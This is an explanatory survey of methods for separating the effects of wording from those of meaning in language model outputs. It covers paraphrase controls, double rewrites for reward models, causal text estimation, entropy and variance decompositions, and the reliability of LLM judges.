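An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that changes to patients' gender and writing style affected language models' medical advice. Yang and colleagues reran part of it with matched paraphrases. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They changed the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language such as exclamations. The four changes, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five statistical measures made 120 tests.

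Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed 17 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Even this result is slightly uncertain, because GPT-5.2 often couldn't make a paraphrase as extensive as the colourful edit. Most of the shortfalls were small, but they all made an effect easier to find.

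With a weaker control, more edits would have appeared to have an effect. Uncertain and colourful language both had several significant effects when the control was a fixed opening sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. When the control was the variation between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model had an effect, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from paraphrasing on any measure. The comparisons with repeated answers and with paraphrases used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

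The method can detect a strong effect of meaning. After a gender swap, the Llama models changed their answers to "Is this patient male?" in 87% and 96% of cases. Adding a year to the patient's age had hardly any effect on their answers to the same question. How much a change of meaning matters therefore depends on the question the model is asked.

With only 100 patient descriptions, the tests could miss small effects, so finding no significant difference does not prove that a model ignores gender. Yang and colleagues also point out that imperfect paraphrases make the test conservative. Suppose gender swaps change 10% of answers and pure rewording changes 6%, but some paraphrases lose a symptom, which changes another 4%. The paraphrases then also change 10% of answers, and the comparison shows no effect of gender. Lost details inflate the linguistic influence in the same way.

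### Size and direction

Flip rates can miss an effect that divergences reveal. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. If a model were evenly split, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models were usually so certain that the answer stayed the same. In the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

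With 4,472 biographies, even that small difference was significant. On a second set of 1,724, the smaller model's flip rates no longer showed a significant difference, but the divergences still did. In simulations, too, divergences were much better than flip rates at detecting effects, especially when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Neither measure records which way the output moves, which limits another of their results. DiscrimEval is a set of decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request, in which researchers vary the person's age, race and gender. Changing the person from white to Black raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

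Suppose changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. A test that compares only the size of the changes may find no difference, even though only the change of race consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues used a directional test for the biographies but not for DiscrimEval, so the DiscrimEval result doesn't show whether the Llama models have a consistent bias.

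### Rewriting a text twice

A paraphrase baseline estimates how much disturbance to expect from an edit. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) try to cancel it instead. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. To test whether a reward model favours positive responses, one could have a language model rewrite each response to be negative and compare the scores, but the rewriter may also fix the spelling or tidy the layout.

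Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites. In one test, they measured whether a reward model scores a film review differently if it starts with a vowel, which it presumably shouldn't. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero.

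The method relies on two assumptions. Let $W$ be the attribute of interest (1 if present, 0 if absent), $Z$ everything that the rewriter leaves alone, and $\xi$ everything that it may change by accident. The first assumption is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it. The second is that the reward is a sum, $f(W,Z) + g(\xi)$. If the original has the attribute, the average difference between the second rewrite and the first is

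$$\big(f(1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[g(\xi)]\big) - \big(f(0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[g(\xi)]\big) = f(1,Z) - f(0,Z)$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone.

The first assumption can fail when the two directions require different kinds of changes. For example, the rewriter may add facts to make an answer longer but drop them to make it shorter. The assumption can also fail when a text lacks the attribute. One original response was a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes so that they were "perfectly square". A positive rewrite followed by a negative one changed this phrase to "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues recommend checking for such cases by hand and using only datasets where the attribute makes sense.

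The second assumption fails if correct spelling raises the reward more for a helpful answer than for an unhelpful one. It is also doubtful for probabilities. If correcting the spelling adds 1 to the log-odds of "positive", a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but a probability of 95% rises only to 98%. When the reward is not a simple sum, the method measures the attribute's effect in texts the rewriter has already tidied, and its effect in the originals may differ.

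*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that act as judges, similarly distinguishes two errors in rewrites meant to change only an irrelevant feature. The rewrite may change what the judge is supposed to assess, or it may change other irrelevant features. Rewriting twice deals with some errors of both kinds. If the first rewrite loses a detail, like the month in the museum example, the second cannot restore it, so the comparison is fair but applies to a vaguer text.

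Reber and colleagues tested three estimates as they added more typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. The estimates from a simple comparison of the original reviews and from a single rewrite became increasingly negative, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. The test was favourable because GPT-4o nearly always corrects spelling, which almost guaranteed that the first assumption held.

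In another test, they used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length. Length alone should have little effect on sentiment. They chose several sets of IMDb reviews, each with a stronger link between length and positive sentiment than the one before, until all the long reviews were positive and all the short ones negative. Because of this link, the simple comparison wrongly showed an effect of length. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link became stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

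For leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of reward models' well-known preference for long answers may therefore come from long answers being better in other ways. One model's developers had designed it to reduce this preference, but the double rewrite suggested that they had reduced it less than the simple comparison implied, and that the model may now penalise complexity.

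### Estimating an effect without rewriting

Sometimes researchers have only existing texts and people's responses to them. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025) estimate how one attribute of a text would affect responses if the rest of the text had the same distribution with and without that attribute.

Suppose readers rate 200 film reviews. Humour adds 1 point to a rating and optimism adds 2. Of the 100 funny reviews, 80 are optimistic, compared with 20 of the 100 serious ones. Funny reviews get an average of 2.6 extra points and serious ones get 0.4, so the simple difference is 2.2 points. Among optimistic reviews alone, the difference between funny and serious ones is 1 point, and it is the same among pessimistic reviews. This 1-point difference is the *isolated* effect of humour.

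An equivalent method gives more weight to rare combinations. Each of the 20 funny, pessimistic reviews gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each of the 80 funny, optimistic ones gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, so each group counts as 100 reviews. Lin and colleagues combine such weights with a second model that predicts the response. The estimate is unbiased if the description of the texts is complete and either the weights or the predictions are correct.

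The description is never complete, though. If it left out optimism in the example, the estimate would remain at 2.2 points. The extra 1.2 points would be *omitted-variable bias*, an effect of something missing from the analysis that the estimate attributes to humour. Lin and colleagues give an upper limit for this bias:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error of the predicted responses and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. The analyst must choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which represent how much the missing features could help explain the responses and the weights, respectively.

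A more detailed description usually improves the predictions but can make the weights enormous. If 99% of the funny reviews had a feature that 99% of the serious ones lacked, some reviews would have a weight of 100. With enough detail, the description reveals whether a review is funny, and the funny reviews have no comparable serious ones. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes the same trade-off. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) reduces the problem by hiding the words that define the attribute before a model creates the description.

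Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews with simulated numbers of "helpful" votes, which depended on ten categories of words. Their estimates of a category's effect approached the true effect as the description grew from two of the other nine categories to all nine. They then used real Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs, with a clinical trial as the standard. This test was less conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero whichever description of the posts they used.

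In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) studied whether polite complaints get faster replies. They distinguish the politeness a writer intends from the politeness a reader perceives, and their main result assumes that the two agree. The same distinction applies to meaning. If a reviewer writes "What a triumph" sarcastically and most readers take it as praise, a researcher has to decide which of the two meanings a paraphrase should preserve.

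Analysts usually can't observe what the writer intended or what the reader perceived, so they rely on a classifier's labels. Pryzant and colleagues prove that if the labels are better than chance, politeness never slows a reply, and the analysis adjusts for the rest of the text, mislabelling only makes the estimated effect smaller. For example, if 10% of the complaints labelled polite and 10% of those labelled impolite are mislabelled, the estimate is 80% of the true effect.

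Researchers need these methods less when they study a language model, because they can edit a text and run the model again. The methods are more useful for studying human readers, or attributes that no rewriter can change without changing something else in the text.

### Political opinions and grammar

Most of the paraphrases so far mix many kinds of change. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, used only specific grammatical changes. They started with 239 policy statements from websites that help voters choose a party. Four rewrites were meant to preserve the meaning, and two reversed it, either with "not" or with a word of opposite meaning. Four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families rated their agreement with each version 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 7.

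The table illustrates the four meaning-preserving rewrites with a made-up statement, "The state should fund museums." The percentages are calculated from the published variances. Each is the variance between the two wordings of a statement, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between statements.

| Rewrite | Illustration | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
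| Passive | "Museums should be funded by the state" | 22% | 12% | 19% | 13% |
| *It*-cleft | "It is museums that the state should fund" | 25% | 25% | 32% | 27% |
| *Wh*-cleft | "What the state should fund is museums" | 24% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Verb and noun | "The state should provide funding for museums" | 7% | 8% | 15% | 7% |

The policy matters more than the grammar in every case, but the grammar has a noticeable effect. In Gemma 4B, the typical difference between two wordings was 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the rewrite. Some of this difference may be reasonable. For example, "It is museums that the state should fund" can suggest that the state should fund only museums, so a supporter of theatres might hesitate to agree.

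Huang and colleagues found that larger models' answers varied less between wordings. The answers also varied less between statements, because the larger models gave more neutral or uncertain answers. For *it*-clefts in the Gemma models, the two effects almost cancelled out, and the share stayed at 25%.

The flip rate here is the fraction of statement pairs for which the model kept its opinion when it should have reversed it, or reversed it when it should have kept it. Depending on the rewrite, it ranged from 3.5% to 27.0% in Gemma 4B and from 0% to 14.3% in Qwen 14B. But it counts only pairs where the model clearly leaned one way on both versions, and Qwen 14B leaned clearly in only about half of cases. If a rewrite moved the model from agreement to neutrality, the flip rate would not include that change.

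Reversing a statement's meaning produced more flips and more variance than preserving it. Huang and colleagues take both as evidence that the models do not fully grasp negation. The flips support this, but the variance doesn't, because a model that rates a policy 6 and its negation 2 has understood both statements, and its ratings vary a lot. A model that ignored "not" would give both versions the same rating, so there would be no variance between them.

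### Inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the model a rewrite affects its ratings. They used activation patching, a form of causal tracing. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers ran the original statement and saved one layer's numbers at the last position in the prompt. They then ran the rewritten statement, replaced the numbers at the same layer and position with the saved ones, and let the model finish. If its ratings returned to those for the original statement, changing those numbers was enough to produce the difference in ratings.

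Replacing the whole output of a middle-to-late layer had the strongest effect. Replacing only the output of the attention component (which combines information from different tokens) or of the component that follows it had a much smaller effect. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite preserved or reversed the meaning.

The success of the late layers is partly guaranteed, because the model's next token depends on the final layer's output at the last position. Replacing that output restores the original answer whatever caused the change. Restoration already becomes strong before the final layer, which is more informative. Even so, the change may have started earlier, at the reworded part of the statement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found places sufficient to restore the answer, but not the origin of the change.

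For the reversing rewrites, the analysis included only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its opinion. The similar patterns therefore suggest that the model processes "not", which should change its answer, in much the same way as a cleft, which should not. This makes it unlikely that a separate part of the model handles wording and could simply be switched off. The evidence is thin, though, because for most of the meaning-preserving rewrites, only Gemma 4B produced enough flips to analyze.

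In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied how the numbers for different tokens vary together in each layer. One measure compares how strongly tokens vary together across different answer options with how strongly they do so within each option. In the late layers, changes of meaning altered this measure more than superficial control edits did. But rewrites that preserved the meaning also altered it strongly, sometimes more than changes of meaning did. Eliasof concludes that the test does not isolate meaning from wording.

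A stricter test used short puzzles such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" One edit changed "left of" to "right of", and another renamed the people Clara and David. Neither changed the number of tokens. Changing the relation had the larger effect on a late-layer measure in both models tested, with 30 puzzles for one and 20 for the other. However, the measure depends on which option is correct, and reversing the relation makes Bob the correct answer, so part of the effect comes from relabelling the options.

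A model's internal state can change a lot without affecting its answer. Renaming Alice in a puzzle should change many of the numbers inside the model, even if it solves the puzzle perfectly both times. A measure of internal change therefore can't replace one based on outputs.

### One effect or the whole dataset

An entropy split would not answer the hospital's question about gender. The patient's gender and symptoms are both part of the semantic content, so a model could have a high semantic share whichever it relied on. Editing only one attribute can distinguish these two cases, and a directional measure can show who benefits.

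But the effect of an edit doesn't measure how often the attribute varies in real texts. Suppose adding a certain remark to a review lowers the chance of a positive label from 90% to 10%. If half of all reviews contain the remark and the reviews are otherwise alike, the mutual information between the remark and the output is 0.368 nats. If only one review in 100 contains it, the mutual information is 0.017 nats, even though adding it has the same effect. The entropy split accounts for these frequencies, and it also includes attributes that nobody thought to test.

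Researchers could use both methods on the same texts. After generating paraphrases for the entropy split, they could make one edit to each text that changes its meaning, and calculate the edit's divergence with the same formula. They would also need new paraphrases as a control, because rewriting a whole passage for eleven-year-olds changes far more words than swapping a few pronouns.

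## How can the split be made when answers are free text or scores?

The entropy method requires a fixed list of possible answers and the model's probability for each one. Free-text answers have no such list. A model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", and calculating entropy over the exact texts would count these as three different answers. Many models also return only text, without probabilities, so researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers.

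Scores from 0 to 10 form a fixed list, but entropy doesn't depend on their order. If one wording of a question always gets a 7 and another always gets an 8, the mutual information between wording and score is 0.693 nats, the same as if the scores were 0 and 10.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, takes the size of the differences into account. It also divides into parts in much the same way as entropy. Let $S$ be the content of a question, $X$ its wording and $Y$ the score. The law of total variance, applied twice, gives

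$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y|S]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y|X]\,|\,S)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y|X)\big]$$

The first term is the variance between questions with different content, which corresponds to semantic influence. The second is the variance between wordings of the same question, which corresponds to linguistic influence. The third is the variance between repeated answers to exactly the same text.

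Suppose someone asks a model to score how healthy two foods are, with two wordings for each food, and repeats each question once.

| Food | Wording | Scores | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Porridge | "How healthy is it?" | 8, 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Porridge | "How good is it for you?" | 6, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Crisps | "How healthy are they?" | 2, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Crisps | "How good are they for you?" | 4, 6 | 5 | 1 |

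The means for the two foods are 8 and 4, which have a variance of 4. The means for the two wordings of each question differ by 2, which gives a variance of 1. Repeated answers also have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6. Leaving out the variance from repeated answers, as the entropy method does, gives a semantic share of 4/5, or 80%.

Small samples distort this split too. With only two answers per wording, the means would differ by chance even if wording had no effect. Chance would account for about half of the variance of 1 attributed to wording here.

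### Grouping answers by meaning

One way to handle free text is to sort the answers into classes by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes in three steps. A model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is calculated from the group sizes. Two answers go in the same group if each follows from the other.

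Suppose five of ten answers read "Paris", three read "It's Paris" and two read "Rome". The entropy of the exact texts is 1.030 nats. After grouping the answers by meaning, the split is 80% to 20%, and the entropy is 0.500 nats.

Semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning, is easy to confuse with semantic influence, which depends on grouping its inputs by meaning. If a model always answers "Paris" to one wording of a question and "Rome" to another, the semantic entropy is zero for each wording, even though the answer depends entirely on the wording. To measure that dependence, researchers have to group both inputs and answers. They can ask several paraphrases of a question, group all the answers by meaning, and subtract the average entropy for single wordings from the entropy of the pooled answers. In this example, the difference is 0.693 nats. Hou and colleagues made the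 same calculation with clarifications instead of paraphrases.

Grouping treats every pair of answers as either the same or different. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* gives the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate", where the first is closer to the second than to the third. The paper replaces the groups with a table of similarities between all the answers, each from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing every entry by the number of answers makes the table's eigenvalues add up to 1, so one can calculate their entropy as if they were probabilities. This is the *von Neumann entropy* from quantum physics.

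For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325 nats. The entropy would be 0.693 nats if the answers were unrelated and zero if they were identical. The result depends on the similarity measure, which may give "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" a high score.

The same work proves that the split into a part between inputs and a part within them is valid for any concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy, von Neumann entropy and variance.

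### Answers as points in space

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox and colleagues use variance to make the split for free text. They convert each answer into an embedding and calculate the variance of each coordinate across the answers. The sum of these variances, which is the trace of the covariance matrix, is the average squared distance of the answers from their centre. This total is the sum of $U_b$, the variance between the average embeddings for different wordings, and $U_w$, the variance among answers to the same wording.

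Their *prompt sensitivity ratio* for a question is

$$\rho = \frac{U_b + \epsilon}{U_b + U_w + 2\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. The ratio covers one question at a time, so it contains no variance between questions and is not a linguistic share. In the porridge example, it would be 50%, although wording accounts for only 20% of the variance that comes from the input.

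Cox and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. They collected six or twelve answers per question and varied how many paraphrases of the question these answers came from. They then tested whether a high total variance predicted a wrong answer by measuring how often a wrong answer had a higher variance than a right one. Guessing would score 50%. They call this calibration, but it is different from matching average confidence to accuracy.

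For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the figure was 79.0% with six answers to one wording, 84.9% with one answer to each of six wordings, and 83.5% with twelve answers to one wording. Using six wordings was therefore at least as good as doubling the number of answers. The pattern was the same on Natural Questions, where the figures were 66.8%, 69.6% and 69.2% in the same order. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy, whereas making the model's answers more random did.

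Cox and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model trained further using human feedback. The table shows the average ratio for twelve answers per question. The last column shows the ratio they expect from a model that ignores wording, which is 1 divided by the number of answers per wording.

| Wordings × answers | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | No sensitivity |
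| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 6 | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 16.7% |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% | 33.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 50.0% |

Every ratio is above the expected level, and the chat model's is always higher than the base model's. Cox and colleagues conclude that some models do not reason consistently about the meaning of their inputs, and that the chat model's training may have made it more dependent on wording.

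### Does sensitivity to wording show a failure to understand?

The ratios are weak evidence for this conclusion, partly because of how the formula treats unanimous answers. If all twelve answers are the same, $U_b$ and $U_w$ are both zero and the ratio is $\epsilon/2\epsilon$, or 50%. So a question on which wording makes no difference raises the average whenever the expected level is below 50%.

This could explain most of the table. Suppose the base model gave unanimous answers to 52% of the TriviaQA questions and wording had no effect on its answers to the rest. Its average ratio would then be 0.52 × 50% + 0.48 × 16.7% = 34% with two wordings and 38% with three, and both match the observed figures. The chat model's first two TriviaQA figures fit a unanimity rate of about 64%. A higher rate is plausible because training on human feedback often makes a model's answers less varied. Cox and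 colleagues do not give the rates, so this explanation is untested.

In the last row, the figure would be 50% if the answers were unanimous or if the model were insensitive to wording, so the excess of 3 to 5 percentage points probably does come from wording. But the chat model is only 0.7 and 1.2 points above the base model in that row. Error prediction gives better evidence that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. On TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one improved the chat model's figure from 79.2% to 83.6%, but the base model's only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

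Even a correctly measured ratio depends on how random the model's answers are. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They repeated each comparison with up to 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, collecting more than a million verdicts.

The estimates first had to be corrected for the chance differences that come from having few verdicts per wording. The correction works by never comparing a verdict with itself. In one check, a judge received identical instructions labelled as different wordings, so the effect of wording should have been zero. With two verdicts per wording, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. The correction can also change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. In one comparison, Qwen3.6 had a higher uncorrected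 estimate than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019) but a lower corrected one (0.005 against 0.018).

They then lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, from 1 to 0. Qwen's repeated verdicts became almost identical, but the corrected effect of wording rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate stayed at 0.055 because the fall in chance variation offset this rise.

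Suppose a model judging two answers prefers the first with a probability of 60% under one wording of its instructions and 40% under another. At a temperature of 0, it always chooses the more probable verdict, so the probabilities become 100% and 0%. The difference between the wordings grows from 20 percentage points to 100, although the model's weights and its understanding of the instructions haven't changed.

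Sensitivity to wording can also come from not knowing the answer. Someone who doesn't know who succeeded a Victorian prime minister may understand the question perfectly and still guess differently when it is reworded. The results of Cox and colleagues fit this explanation. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the variance between wordings predicted GPT-3.5's errors almost as well as the total variance did (87.0% against 87.4%), so its answers tended to depend on wording where it was wrong. Low sensitivity is also weak evidence of understanding, since a model that answers "Paris" to every question has no sensitivity to wording.

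### Crossing items, wordings, models and runs

When language models grade essays or chatbot answers, the scores can depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and chance, as well as on the text. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests with human raters, estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each of these sources and from their combinations. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to 120 Chinese essays scored by two people and seven AI models. They found the human scores more reliable overall, but did not vary the wording of the instructions.

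In the simplest design that includes wording, one model answers every item under every wording, several times. Each score is then the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the wording, an *interaction* between the two, and chance variation between runs. The effect of the wording raises or lowers the scores of all items equally. The interaction is the part of the wording's influence that differs from item to item.

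In the porridge example, the two wordings have the same overall mean of 6, so the uniform shift is zero and the whole effect of wording is an interaction. Changing the wording reduces the gap between porridge and crisps from 6 points to 2. If the means for crisps were swapped between the wordings, the second wording would lower both foods by 2 points and the gap would always be 4. The variance due to wording is 1 in both cases, but only the interaction can change a ranking, and it would put crisps first if the two foods' average scores were close enough.

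Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, therefore distinguishes two kinds of error. For scores averaged over $n_v$ wordings and $n_r$ runs of one model, they simplify to

$$\text{ranking error} = \frac{\sigma^2_{iv}}{n_v} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{n_v n_r}, \qquad \text{absolute error} = \text{ranking error} + \frac{\sigma^2_v}{n_v}$$

where $\sigma^2_{iv}$ is the variance of the interaction, $\sigma^2_r$ that of repeated runs and $\sigma^2_v$ that of the uniform shift. The shift matters for a fixed pass mark but not for a ranking.

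Kishore illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 emails by learners of English, from three imaginary models, four wordings and five runs. The uniform shift between wordings accounted for 3.3% of the variance, the interaction of email and wording for 3.2%, and the interaction of email and model for 9.5%. Repeated runs of one model with one wording had an agreement of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But a single score had a reliability of only 0.74 for ranking the emails once other models and wordings were taken into account. Five runs raised this to 0.78, whereas four scores from two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances that produced these figures, so they show how the method works but not how real models behave.

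Studies of real models also find interactions, mostly with the judge, that are larger than uniform shifts. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of prompting strategy accounted for 1.2% of the variance in scores and its interaction with the judge for 5.6%. On mathematics, the interaction reached 29.7%. A strategy that makes one judge stricter may make another more lenient. These strategies are not paraphrases, because they ask a model to work in different ways. The prompts in Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, where 16 models rated transcripts of school lessons, are not paraphrases either. The choice of model and prompt together reliably explained only 15% of the variance in how far the ratings were from pupils' actual progress.

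In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) held the task and answer format constant across wordings. Three judges rated 141 chatbot responses on AILuminate, a safety test. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%, and differences between judges for 43.8%.

These are shares of the variance of the overall average, not of single ratings. The calculation divides the variance from the interaction of item and wording by the number of items times the number of wordings, so the interaction adds almost nothing to the total even if wording changes many individual ratings. The same caution applies to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where all the effects of wording together made up 2.7%. Messing left out a fifth wording because it did not tell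 the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave a letter. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

Estimating the effect of wording requires several wordings and repeated runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in two judges' scores came from running the same prompt again. A study with one run per wording could easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated studies with three wordings and 210 responses. The estimated variance due to wording averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across studies, so a single study could easily miss the effect or estimate it at twice its size.

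Zhu also shows that a reliability ratio, like a semantic share, depends on the texts being scored. In another simulation, a judge's reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the responses varied in quality, even though its error rate stayed at 4.72%.

### Rewording a judge's instructions

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of paraphrased instructions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used five models as judges at a temperature of almost zero, each with five wordings of the instructions, on 33 combinations of dataset and task. They measured agreement between wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

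Rerunning the same instructions gave a kappa of 0.89. Rewording them gave an average of 0.40 across the main tasks, though the paper's text also gives 0.24. Agreement after rewording was highest on whether an answer was supported by its source (0.69) and much lower on the overall quality of a conversation (0.26). At a temperature of 0.7, however, rerunning unchanged instructions gave a kappa of only 0.39, so rewording disturbed the verdicts about as much as ordinary sampling does.

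Low agreement did not always affect rankings. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each wording. For open-ended conversations, where kappa averaged only 0.28, the ranking on one dataset never changed. For the correctness of answers to SQuAD questions, kappa was higher, at 0.47, but 43.3% of the models' positions changed between wordings. A uniform shift in scores would lower kappa without changing any ranking, which may be what happened with the conversations. On SQuAD, the models may have been nearly equal, so small interactions between model and wording could reorder them. Kappa combines the shift and the interaction, whereas estimating a separate variance for each would distinguish these explanations.

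Some of the rewordings may have changed the task. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal answer might pass the first test and fail the second. Annotators who compared pairs of instructions rated how closely they asked for the same evaluation at 76 out of 100 on average. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, on the grounds that rewriting whole sentences in effect creates a new measuring instrument. These changes are less likely to alter the meaning, but they leave out most of the ways two people would word the same instructions.

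People are sensitive to wording too. Subasic and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72. In their study, ten people used the same reworded instructions as the models and reached a kappa of 0.80. The researchers rescaled the human figures to a 0–1 range but do not say whether they did the same for the models, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

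Combining scores from several wordings reduces the effect of any one wording. Averaging the scores from all five gave correlations with human ratings of 0.54 to 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wordings. Accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, but this discards the cases where the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest. When Subasic and colleagues kept those cases and used the average score for them, the result was better than simple averaging on one dataset and worse on the other two.
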